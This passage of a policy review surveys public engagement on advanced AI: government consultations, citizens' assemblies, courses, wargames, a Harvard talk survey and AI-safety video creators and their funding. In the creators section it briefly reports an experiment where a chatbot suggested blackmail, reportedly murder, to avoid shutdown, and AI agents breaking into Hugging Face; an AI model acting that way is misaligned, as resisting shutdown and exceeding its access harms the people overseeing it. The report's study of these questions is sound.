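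AI summits have an additional problem with follow-up. Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* describes informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and agendas that depend on the host. An organiser who wins a promise from one host may have to start again with the next.

### What three governments did with public comments

National governments have the power to act, and they often invite anyone to comment on AI policy. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined what Australia, Colombia and the United States did with the comments they received. For each consultation, they asked how and when the government approached the public, what background material it provided, whether it tried to reach a broad range of people, who responded, and whether it gave evidence of using the comments. They also sorted the respondents by type. The table summarises the three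 cases.

| | Australia | Colombia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Safe and responsible AI | A roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI | AI models with openly available weights |
| Open for comment | 1 June to 4 August 2023 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 20 February to 27 March 2024 |
| Responses | 510 (447 published) | 73 | 326 |
| Largest group | Individuals (36% of those published) | Academics (57.5%) | Individuals (74%) |
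| What the government said about the comments | Interim report linking concerns to measures | Statement that they had improved the roadmap | Mentions in a speech and a report, without details |

The consultations drew very few responses, roughly one for every 50,000 Australians and one for every million Americans. The American consultation, on openly available model weights, was the closest to the long-term future of AI, because anyone can run or modify a powerful model whose weights are public, and such a model is very hard to recall. It had nine main questions and 52 sub-questions. Most respondents answered only a few, and some seemed confused.

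Colombia's consultation timetable gave the public little chance to influence its AI roadmap. The science ministry released the draft two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent had trouble finding it. The ministry published the final roadmap six days after the consultation closed, with its structure and content intact. When Moreno asked, the ministry replied that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and included the relevant ones. Six days was enough time to make small changes, but hardly enough to reconsider the plan.

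Aaronson and Moreno then placed each government on a scale adapted from the International Association for Public Participation, which runs from informing people to letting them decide. They found that all three had informed the public, consulted it and acknowledged its comments, but that none had been "responsive". This seems too harsh on Australia, and giving it the same rating as Colombia hides a large difference between them. Australia's government held a virtual town hall with 345 participants and several roundtables, and its interim report linked the decision to set up a temporary expert group on AI safeguards to submissions asking for specialised oversight. The government therefore acted on public input to a modest extent, although the group operated only until September 2024.

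The study relies mainly on published documents, so it may miss influence that officials didn't record. It also treats responsiveness as good, although the people who answer an open call are rarely typical of the public. In the American consultation, anonymous contributors strongly favoured open models, and a government that followed them would have been obeying the people who felt most strongly. Choosing participants by lot is meant to solve this problem, but members of a citizens' assembly would still need an official reply, and public expectations are low. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD finding that only 32% of people in its member countries think their government would be likely to adopt opinions from a public consultation.

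### A global assembly to set the pace

Some researchers want to give citizens a much larger role. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity, and independent of AI companies and national governments, could help slow the development of the most advanced AI. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

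Leaders of rival AI companies now say they want to slow down but can't do so alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Each company still worries that its competitors will carry on, and the American and Chinese governments have the same worry about each other. Landemore and Tang compare this to a "stag hunt", in which hunters can catch a stag only if everyone stays at their post, but any one of them can leave to catch a hare. The stag is worth more, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will settle for the hare.

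The table gives invented values to one lab's results when it has a single rival.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab holds back | 3 | 0 |
| Lab races | 1 | 1 |

If the lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 3p on average and racing is worth 1. The lab should therefore hold back if p is more than one third. Nobody has to force it, but it needs good grounds for trusting its rival. Landemore and Tang think this requires a way to verify what each lab is doing and a witness whom all sides believe, which is the role the assembly is meant to fill. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. But the labs would engage these evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival government might not believe the findings.

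The argument holds only if a lab values the lead it would gain by racing while its rival holds back less than it values a shared slowdown. If the lab valued that lead at 4 instead of 1, racing would be the better choice whatever the rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, which trust alone doesn't solve. Landemore and Tang reply that a temporary lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That will persuade a government that takes the danger seriously, but one that considers catastrophe very unlikely may still prefer the lead.

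An assembly also can't check for itself whether a lab has secretly trained a larger model. Its members would depend on evaluators, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly's verdict. The assembly could contribute more by deciding how much risk is acceptable, so that evaluators no longer judge labs by a standard the labs set themselves.

### The case for staying local

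*The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Verhulst and Chwalisz, 2025), written before the Paris summit, argues against putting large sums into a single global assembly. Its main objection is that there is "no public authority with teeth" at the global level to carry out the assembly's recommendations. It cites an earlier global assembly on climate change, whose declaration included seven one-sentence statements, such as that governments must affirm and enforce the Paris Agreement. Verhulst and Chwalisz found it hard to identify any concrete effect of that assembly beyond a worthwhile experience for the people who took part.

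They prefer what they call AI localism. People in a city or region know how AI affects their hospitals and schools, can see whether officials respond, and are more likely to trust decisions made locally. A database at GovLab, the research centre Verhulst co-founded, lists 153 local AI initiatives of various kinds. Chwalisz's doubts about a global citizens' assembly deserve some weight because she runs DemocracyNext and so has no general reason to play down such assemblies.

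The case for localism is convincing for questions such as how a hospital should use AI, but much weaker for the long-term future, because a city can't stop a company elsewhere from building a superintelligence that would affect all its residents. The authorities that find it easiest to act on citizens' advice, such as the council in Snohomish County, have the least power over the development of advanced AI.

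Verhulst and Chwalisz don't reject global cooperation. They also suggest assemblies for EU policy, held either in each country on a shared question or across the whole Union. This is probably the most promising middle course. The EU has binding AI legislation and a large market, so citizens could advise an authority with some power over the developers of the most advanced models.

### Legitimacy, competence, speed and enforcement

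Polls can't easily settle what the public wants from AI regulation, because they give only a broad indication of how people might judge a particular proposal. Frazier (2026) makes this point in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* when introducing an interview with Tang. An assembly can go into more detail, but it has to explain why a few hundred people should speak for billions.

Landemore's answer is to start with far more people. Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes a process in three stages, which she published in August 2026:

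1. AI companies would use chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should do and never do. Models would turn the answers into a draft global constitution for AI within months.
2. People from around the world would discuss and revise the draft online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would lead up to a global assembly that could approve, change or replace the text.

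The first stage has obvious gaps. The Global Network Initiative report counts 2.2 billion people who are still offline. Landemore also cites an Economist investigation of 25 leading models, whose answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in any of the 88 countries surveyed. Some were more secular or individualist than any society. A model used to summarise the world's opinions might therefore distort them in the same direction. Landemore accepts that the draft would have limited legitimacy, but notes that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. The comparison shows that a flawed beginning can lead to something better, but not that the people left out had any reason to accept the original text.

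The first stage would also share the weakness of company-funded polls, because it would depend on companies whose products the constitution is supposed to restrain. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* warns that such exercises may only be a sophisticated way of seeking approval. Landemore wants the UN to convene the final assembly so that the companies don't own the process. But the companies would still have asked the first questions and produced the first draft, which later participants might find hard to discard.

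Ordinary citizens are competent to handle some parts of a decision about AI but not others, according to Xiyue (2026) in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, an essay on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. Citizens' assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept, and to reviewing afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. They shouldn't diagnose a technical incident, because that takes specialist knowledge and quick work, and because sharing the details could be dangerous. They also can't run the response to an emergency, but they can decide in advance what officials may do in one.

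If this division of roles were applied to the pace of AI, citizens would decide what level of danger justifies a halt, evaluators would judge whether a model has reached it, officials would order the halt, and a later assembly would review what they did. The division is sensible, but the technical and political roles overlap. Experts disagree enormously about the probability of a catastrophe, so a limit of, say, 1% is of little use until someone decides whose estimate counts, and that decision is both technical and political. Citizens could help by setting rules beforehand, such as requiring a halt if any one of three independent teams puts the risk above the limit.

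Speed may be less of a problem than critics expect. The People's Panel took six weeks from design to delivery, although Landemore starts with chatbots because she thinks only an online consultation would be fast enough. The global coalition, by contrast, was still planning its poll more than a year after the coalition's launch. A worldwide assembly would need translation and far more recruitment than a panel of 11 people in London. Still, these cases suggest that raising money and getting official agreement can take longer than deliberating. A standing assembly would avoid repeating those steps each time. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* reports that a meeting of 99 officials, academics, business people and members of the public in Edinburgh in spring 2026 asked the British government to create one.

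A permanent assembly might also help with follow-up, because it could ask ministers what they had done with its last report. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* criticises research for concentrating on sortition and deliberation, and argues for more attention to "enduring democratic publics". This is a fair challenge, particularly to one-off assemblies, because once their members have gone home there may be no organised group left to put pressure on a government that ignores them.

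Enforcement is the hardest problem for a global assembly. Landemore wants its constitution to work like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners cite. She also suggests that countries refusing to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. Those penalties would have force only if the countries and companies that control the chips agreed to impose them, and some of these are leading the AI race. A government that expects superintelligence to give it a decisive advantage may also care less about a reputation for breaking promises. The Universal Declaration gained influence over decades, and a norm that develops that slowly could come too late for a technology that may change radically within a few years.

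Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a more immediate penalty. A randomly selected council of American citizens would choose a small set of model constitutions, and a company would have to adopt one of them to get federal contracts. The government already decides which products it buys, so the proposal wouldn't need a treaty or a new international authority. But a company could give up the contracts, and one that adopted an approved constitution could keep building more powerful models as fast as before.

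## Courses, public talks and scenario exercises

The main purpose of courses, public talks and scenario exercises is to teach people about AI, whereas assemblies and deliberative polls teach people so that they can give a considered opinion. Most AI courses for the general public teach AI literacy, which means understanding and using today's tools. Far fewer cover where the technology is heading.

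### AI literacy and courses on advanced AI

The University of Helsinki and the Finnish company MinnaLearn launched Elements of AI, one of the biggest AI literacy courses, in 2018. By the course's own count, it has had more than 2 million sign-ups from 170 countries. It is free, needs no coding and takes about 30 hours of reading and exercises, according to the University of Helsinki's *Elements of AI online course now available in Ukrainian*. Aschemann reports in *Open Online Course Elements of AI* that about 40% of participants are women and a quarter are over 45.

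Far fewer people finish Elements of AI than sign up for it. FCAI's *Elements of AI online course now available in 21 EU countries* gave a completion rate of 15.9% across the EU in 2021. *Interest in AI in Czechia Remains Strong*, from the Czech provider, reports 11,498 certificates for 37,288 enrolments, or 31%. If the worldwide rate is between the two, roughly 320,000 to 620,000 people have completed the course. That is still a very large audience for this field, but the course teaches what AI is and how it affects society, with little on whether anyone should build superintelligence.

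BlueDot Impact's short introductory course is much closer to that question. According to *The Future of AI Course*, a listing on an effective altruism website, it covers how current systems work, why very powerful AI could arrive this decade, the main opportunities and risks, and how to influence what happens. BlueDot's own page, *The Future of AI*, now gives the length as 90 minutes instead of two hours. Students try out AI tools in their browser and get a certificate at the end. BlueDot doesn't say there how many people start or finish the course, so its effect on public understanding is unknown. An event notice, also titled *The Future of AI*, advertised an in-person version in Dubai.

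BlueDot Impact's main course, *AGI Strategy*, takes 25 hours, spread over five days or five weeks. AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly what this report calls advanced AI. Each of the five units has three hours of reading and writing, then a two-hour group discussion by video with a facilitator. The first four units cover the race to build AGI, the causes of AI progress, the ways AI could do serious harm and possible strategies. In the last unit, students plan what they will do in response.

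BlueDot Impact's AGI strategy course is free and doesn't require a technical background, but BlueDot rejects more than half of applicants. It looks for people who are already taking action, such as applying for jobs or going to events. *Is the AGI strategy course right for you* directs anyone who hasn't yet thought seriously about the risks to the 90-minute course first. This makes sense for an organisation that wants to fill jobs, but it means teaching with live discussion goes mainly to people who already care about the risks.

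| Course | Length | Price | Enrolment | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements of AI | About 30 hours | Free | Over 2 million | 16% (EU, 2021); 31% (Czechia) |
| The Future of AI | 90 minutes | Free | – | – |
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | Free | By application; over half rejected | – |

Price is rarely the obstacle to taking a course. The University of Bristol's AI literacy course, for example, is free and takes about 12 hours. An alumni donation of £50,000 helped to pay for it, according to the university's *Free distance learning course demystifies the world of AI*. However, UAL's *Introduction to AI Online Short Course*, which looks at how AI could reshape society and politics, costs at least £390.

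CivAI, a Californian non-profit, tries to make the subject less abstract by building software that lets people see for themselves what AI can do. One recent demonstration is about turning an AI "evil". CivAI has given more than 100 briefings since 2023. It briefs civil society groups for free on topics such as deepfakes and fraud against the elderly, and governments on elections and biological risks. It also puts interactive versions of its demonstrations online.

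CivAI calls this kind of evidence "incontrovertible" because users interact with it first-hand. A demonstration does show that a system can do a particular thing, but it can't show how often that happens outside the demonstration or what a much more capable system would do. Those last two questions are the ones people disagree about when they discuss the long-term future.

Existential Hope, a project on positive visions of the future, runs a course in which students imagine possible worlds with advanced AI. elteerkers, who announced the course on the EA Forum, described this "worldbuilding" as a way into the subject for people without technical training. The guest lecturers include the economist Anton Korinek, Hannah Ritchie of the website Our World in Data, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, who speaks on existential risk. Starting with a future that students would want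 to live in may be gentler than starting with a list of catastrophes, but it could equally make the difficult parts seem easier than they are.

### What evaluations of teaching have found

A few researchers have tested AI teaching properly, but only for AI literacy. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people act as a language model being trained. The researchers recruited 313 Americans online in December 2025. Those who did the exercise scored 55.2 on a measure of AI literacy, compared with 51.4 in a control group given different material. The gap is a little over half a standard deviation, which is respectable for one short online exercise. But participants rated their own literacy, and people who have just done a lively exercise may only feel better informed.

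In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), interactive simulations and static lessons both improved scores, and which format worked better depended on the topic.

Whether a course looks successful can also depend on what the study measures. *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) evaluated training that accompanied a robotics competition. Trainees did significantly better on the unit quizzes, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. They may have learned the lessons without becoming more AI-literate in general, or the groups may have been too small to show an improvement (the first had only 13 trainees). *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025) describes a university-wide course after which people rated themselves more than a point higher on statements such as "I can define artificial intelligence". The survey included only people who stayed to the end, and many of the non-technical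 students found the readings hard.

There seems to be no published controlled or long-term study of a course or scenario exercise on where advanced AI is heading. BlueDot has published attendance figures for some older courses. Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, reported that 67% of participants came to the eighth session and 50% completed a project. These rates are high for an online course, but the students had passed a selection process, and the figures measure persistence rather than learning.

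In *How educational courses help build fields*, a BlueDot co-founder acknowledges that people take a course because the topic already interests them, so "you'll never know the counterfactual", meaning what they would have done without the course. I don't think this rules out estimating a course's effect.

BlueDot turns away more than half of its applicants, so it could admit borderline ones by lottery and, a year later, compare those admitted with those turned away. The co-founder also suggests the simpler option of giving participants tests or coursework. Neither would be expensive given BlueDot's budget.

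### How scenario exercises work

In scenario exercises, people make decisions instead of listening. Each player takes the role of a government, a company or some other actor, and a facilitator works out the consequences of their choices. The method comes from military wargames.

Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State universities developed Intelligence Rising, which now exists in five versions for different audiences, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* (CSER is Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk). Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, explain the rules, which in outline are:

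1. Players form teams, typically two governments and two technology companies.
2. In each round, every team chooses up to two policy actions, which it can make up freely, and decides which areas of AI research to invest in. No team knows what the others have chosen.
3. The facilitator resolves all the actions together, taking account of each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power.
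4. Research moves teams along a "technology tree" towards more advanced AI. New applications also create problems, which players can try to fix.
5. Play continues through further rounds, possibly as far as AI that would transform society as much as the industrial revolution did. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but there are also outcomes in which everyone loses.

For example, the American team might publicly propose a safety treaty and secretly order a cyberattack on a Chinese company in the same round. The facilitator would decide whether the attack succeeds and whether anyone finds out. Afterwards, players usually discuss what happened and explain their decisions, including why breaking a treaty seemed reasonable.

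A game takes four or five hours. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios (*Seeing the future of AI*, 2025) that attempts at a much shorter version don't work, and that online players "tend to lose interest or work on emails". But a player commenting on *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design*, who had taken part in a 90-minute game and in an AI Futures wargame of more than six hours, thought they had learned about as much from the short one.

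The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, designed an exercise with fewer formal rules. The Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance advertised a session of it in *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*. The scenario starts in January 2028, when an American company has built an AI that codes as well as its best engineers. Players take the roles of the US government, the company's leadership, its safety team, China, the press and public, and the AIs themselves. They have to play these roles realistically. Each turn lasts about half an hour and covers one to three months of the scenario. A facilitator called "Reality" plays the rest of the world and rolls dice when an outcome is uncertain. The session takes three to four hours.

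These games give players a feel for why a government or company might race even when it fears the result, which is hard to get from a lecture. They are much less reliable as forecasts. Races between companies emerge in most games of Intelligence Rising, but the designers built the game so that companies pull ahead unless governments act early. A player who leaves convinced that a race is inevitable may therefore have learned only how the game works. Gruetzemacher and colleagues draw on the experience of three facilitators who also helped to design the game and write the paper, and they acknowledge that this pushes the stories in particular directions.

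The exercises have hardly reached the general public. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cover 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024. Five took place at effective altruism conferences, with 20 to 60 players each. The other 38 usually had 8 to 12 players, which suggests perhaps 400 to 750 people in four years. The hosts included universities, student groups, think tanks and AI companies, and at least 39 games included people working, or training to work, in AI development or governance. Intelligence Rising tells players in a briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, that the organisers chose them for their background in AI or its regulation.

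RAND, an American research organisation, aims its exercises at decision-makers. Its *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders and academics. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes one series in which 119 officials, analysts and experts responded to a pandemic that began with the accidental release of a virus designed by AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) covers sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played cabinet ministers. Such sessions may affect policy more than sessions with the same number of members of the public, but they do not give the public a say.

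Community events like the one in Montréal reach a wider group, though mostly people who already follow the subject. *Rehearsing the Future* argues that scenario exercises could move from militaries and policy elites into classrooms and non-profits, and offers a free version for one player. The main obstacle is probably the need for a facilitator who knows enough about AI, business and international relations to judge any move that players invent.

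### The Harvard book-talk survey

Public talks are easier to organise, and one has produced the most detailed evidence so far on how an event about existential risk affects its audience. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at a Harvard Science Book Talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. He summarised the book's argument in 13 minutes, then spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, and 13 minutes answering the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, including that language models may be easier to align with human values because they learn from human writing.

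*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports an anonymous survey that attendees took on their phones before and after the event. Of roughly 180 attendees, 129 answered the first survey and 113 the second, and the researchers could match 89 who answered both. About half of these 89 worked outside academia, 15% were retired, and four were undergraduates. Nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the arguments on AI existential risk or were experts, and one had heard nothing about them.

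The survey asked three main questions:

- **Risk:** how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, assuming that companies develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, from under 5% to above 95%.
- **Confidence:** how sure they were of that answer, on a scale from 1 to 5.
- **Priority:** whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

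The audience was worried from the start, and its average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median went from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares give as a rise from 50% to 70%. That makes the change look much bigger than it was, because a median can jump a whole range when a few people near the middle change their answers. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 raised their estimate and 6 lowered it.

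Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02, and the share who were very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority was already at 93% and rose to 96%, while strong agreement rose from 73% to 85%.

The people who knew least beforehand moved most. The table leaves out the one person who had heard nothing, except in the total.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Unchanged | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
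|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 |

Newcomers and experts had started with similar estimates, so the gap between them emerged during the event. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have been better able to appreciate the counterarguments. That's possible, but only two experts changed their answers, and most of the experts had presumably heard the arguments before.

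Chance is a poor explanation for the overall shift. If people who changed their minds were equally likely to go either way, a split of 29 to 6 would be very rare. The paper gives a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1, which compares two models of those 35 people. In one, each has a 29/35 chance of moving up, and in the other a 50% chance:

(29/35)^29 × (6/35)^6 ÷ (1/2)^35 ≈ 3,700

The ratio somewhat overstates the support for the first model, because that model's probability comes from the same data it is used to explain. More importantly, the ratio doesn't show why people moved.

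The study had no control group. This matters less than it would over a month, because hardly anything else could have changed people's minds within about an hour. However, the study didn't compare the event with a different one. Newcomers might have moved just as far in the opposite direction after an hour with an articulate sceptic. If so, the result would show that newcomers are persuadable but reveal little about the argument. Participants may also have given the answers they thought were expected, as Kestin and Soares accept, though the anonymous survey should have reduced this effect.

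Self-selection also limits the result. People who choose to spend an evening on a book with this title are clearly unusual. By comparison, AI researchers who answered a nearly identical question in 2023 gave a median of 5%, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey agreed with the statement on global priority. The attendees who answered both surveys may also have been the most engaged. If the 40 people who took only the first survey hadn't changed their views, the average rise across everyone who took it would have been about 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

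The rise in confidence can be read at least as easily as a warning as it can as a sign that people were genuinely updating their beliefs, which is how Kestin and Soares interpret it. People with only a little prior familiarity gained 0.8 points of confidence, more than any other group, after an hour on a question that divides specialists. The survey didn't test whether participants could explain the argument or the main objections to it, so it measured persuasion rather than learning. Nobody surveyed them again a month later.

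### Whether this is teaching or advocacy

Soares was campaigning for his book's conclusion, and the title made that clear to the audience. The objection is harder to answer when an organisation worried about AI offers what it calls a course. BlueDot introduces *AGI Strategy* to people who "don't think the people building AGI have a serious plan", and illustrates the course with quotations from prominent people about how powerful or dangerous AI could become. It includes no quotations arguing that advanced AI is far off or that people exaggerate its risks. A student who arrives already worried, reads material chosen by worried people and discusses it with others like them may become more certain without having heard a good case against their view.

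BlueDot's co-founder distinguishes advocacy, which persuades people that a problem matters, from education, which then gives them the knowledge to work on it. This distinction works for a course on malaria, because nearly everyone agrees that malaria matters. But much of the dispute about advanced AI is over whether there is a problem that matters, so a course that assumes there is one is partly advocacy.

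One of several practices organisers can point to in reply is teaching the objections. The syllabus of BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has an item called "Examining the objections", followed by one in which students write their own assessment of the situation. This single item on objections comes near the end of the fourth unit, after a whole unit on pathways to harm, so students have probably made up their minds by the time they reach it. It could easily be moved earlier.

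BlueDot also publishes its course materials, so critics can see what it has included and left out. Its co-founder counts this as a benefit of having a curriculum, because people can only criticise a framework once someone has written it down. A third practice is to put a questioner on stage, as Harvard did. Kestin collected objections beforehand from colleagues and from people who work on AI safety, which is better than relying on the audience's questions, though a second speaker who believed the objections would have been better still.

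Some early critics of BlueDot's courses worried that teaching people about AGI would inspire them to build it. The organisers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI anyway. The worry hasn't entirely gone away, since BlueDot now advertises that its alumni work at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all of which are trying to build AGI.

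Courses on present-day AI aren't neutral either. Elements of AI aims to make people feel "empowered, not threatened" by the technology, and its website quotes a Finnish minister on the need to find diverse uses for AI. But a student may understand the course well and still feel threatened. The fairest test for either kind of course would be to have people who disagree with the organisers check the materials, then ask students to state the other side's case in terms its supporters would accept.

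## Videos and online creators, and what an hour of attention costs

The Harvard talk had an audience of about 180, while a popular video about the same risks can reach millions. A few small teams make most of the well-known videos, and donors who worry about existential risk pay for much of the work. The audience figures are fairly reliable, but there is very little evidence on how the videos affect viewers.

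### The main channels

Rob Miles is the first YouTuber most people in AI safety think of. He explains technical ideas to the camera, and many viewers found him through Computerphile, a channel about computing. By September 2025 people had spent about 773,000 hours watching his own channel. His AI videos for Computerphile added an estimated 1.6 million hours.

Rational Animations makes animated films about AI risk and related subjects. It had 351,000 subscribers, 46 videos and a team of about 40 in April 2025, according to vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025). OutlierKit, which analyses YouTube channels, estimates that it releases roughly one video every ten weeks.

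80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, runs the video channel AI in Context. Chana and Floyd write in *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* that the channel should "inform, entertain, and energize" people about the risks of AI and what they can do about them. The channel's first video, a retelling of the *AI 2027* scenario, has passed 10 million views. People watched for about ten minutes on average, according to a comment on *Retrospective and learnings from AI in Context*. Another commenter there complained that the video left out important caveats about the scenario.

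Drew Spartz runs AI Species, which had more than 300,000 subscribers in April 2026. His video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down flopped until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder". It then drew 10 million views. Spartz took the murder detail from Anthropic's paper, but a creator who learns from this episode will lead with the most frightening detail available. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), a Chinese essay on who is making people anxious about AI, criticises headlines and short videos for repeating that a model chose blackmail 96% of the time without mentioning that the researchers had closed off every acceptable alternative.

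### Who funds and trains creators

Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for Rational Animations over two years, according to Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024). The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 video and other media projects through an accelerator that plans to spend $100,000 a month. One creator it supports, SciencePetr, has about 40,000 subscribers and has made or is making three videos for BlueDot. According to his funding application, Manifund's *AI safety YouTube channel*, the videos reach existing subscribers but rarely appear in YouTube's suggestions.

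Other programmes train people. Mox, a venue in San Francisco, advertised a paid three-month fellowship for 20 creators. Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, had suggested running a fellowship there. He later co-founded the Frame Fellowship, which may have grown out of that suggestion.

Frame selected 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for an eight-week programme in early 2026 and required them to devote 60% of their content to AI's effects on society. *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, by Chen's co-founder, reports more than 260 pieces of content and an estimated 7 million views, or about 27,000 views per piece. After the programme, 60% of the fellows got funding or contracts from groups such as the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI and BlueDot. The programme may therefore do more to supply existing organisations with communicators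 than to produce independent ones.

In July 2026, nearly 60 creators moved into a conference centre in Berkeley for a month-long bootcamp. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute paid part of the cost. Transformer's *Plz Don't Kill Us*, named after the bootcamp, reports that fellows had to post a short video every day or leave. The organisers wanted creators who could build trust with their own audiences, so they told fellows they didn't have to mention AI. One fellow with 1.3 million followers, mostly for fashion and beauty, posted about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face. Another's video correcting misinformation about data centres' water use got more than 6 million views.

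An organiser said he would encourage videos that argue against taking extinction seriously, but the reporter watched hundreds of the fellows' videos and never saw one. People who spend a month with hosts they admire may come to share their views without being asked.

The Center for AI Safety (2026) is trying to recruit people who are already famous. In early October it launched three initiatives to mobilise public voices on AI safety, including creators and the music industry. Team Human appears to be the one for creators. Creators and their followers sign a statement calling for a global AI slowdown, and the center will deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. Team Human says in *#TeamHuman* that its creators have more than 300 million subscribers in total. They include Mark Rober (83 million) and the science channel Kurzgesagt (26 million).

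The total counts people more than once if they follow several of these channels, and a creator can sign without making a video. The signatories also have different reasons, such as fighting misinformation or protecting the environment. Still, Rober has more than 200 times as many subscribers as Rational Animations had in 2025, so even one video from a creator that size could matter a lot.

### Payment and disclosure

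Viewers can allow for a sponsor's interests only if they know about the sponsor. In a report republished by The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, The Washington Post investigated creators who warn about AI and identified some of the paid work. ControlAI, for example, sponsored an episode of the science channel SciShow that drew 1.8 million views. The reporters don't address whether the creators told viewers about the payments.

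Hank Green, the YouTuber behind SciShow, said he wants his audience to hear a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel. He leans towards thinking the idea that AI would kill us is "silly". Viewers might not guess his view from an episode ControlAI paid for, even with a clear label.

Some offers seem to leave creators less freedom. The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder said in a September 2026 video that a lobby group had offered her a high fee to warn that AI would destroy humanity. According to Huxiu, the group wouldn't name its funder and had decided which papers she should cite and how frightened she should look. She refused. This account is second-hand, and a single offer doesn't show how common such deals are.

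Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found in November 2026 that companies or their allies had probably also paid more than 80 influencers to promote largely pro-industry articles. Most of the posts didn't mention any sponsor.

### The viewer-minute estimate

Donors who pay for videos want to know which ones are worth the money. In September 2025, Abramovitch and Chen tried to compare AI safety channels the way GiveWell, a charity evaluator, compares health charities (*Early work on “GiveWell for AI Safety”*). Marcus Abramovitch did most of the analysis. Chen writes in the introduction to Abramovitch's newsletter version, *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, that AI safety videos are among Manifund's most popular projects. The evaluators therefore had some reason to hope that videos would do well, though they published their working.

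Their unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar = (views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm) ÷ cost

| Input | Meaning | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Views and length | Number of views and minutes per video | YouTube's data |
| Share watched | Average fraction of the video that people watch | Creators' data where they supplied it, otherwise an assumed 33% |
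| Cost | Spending and the value of unpaid time, minus revenue | Creators' figures, grant records and estimates |
| Audience quality (Qa) | 1 for an average person in the world, more for someone influential or likely to work on AI | Judgement |
| Fidelity (Qf) | How valuable a minute is compared with a minute of an average Rob Miles video | Judgement |
| Alignment of message (Qm) | From 1 for the message the evaluator most wants to spread to −1 for its opposite | Judgement |

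AI Species and the podcast *Cognitive Revolution* ranked near the top, and AI in Context also did well. Rational Animations came eighth, with or without the quality weights. Abramovitch subtracted the $500,000 that *Cognitive Revolution* had earned from its cost of about $750,000 and scored it on the remaining $250,000. On its full cost, its score would have been a third as high.

Michael Dickens, a commenter, re-ranked the channels without quality weights. The first column of figures below is based only on views. The last column gives each channel's rank when he combined views with minutes watched.

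| Channel | Views per dollar | Place on views and minutes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Michaël Trazzi's TikTok clips | 217 | 5 |
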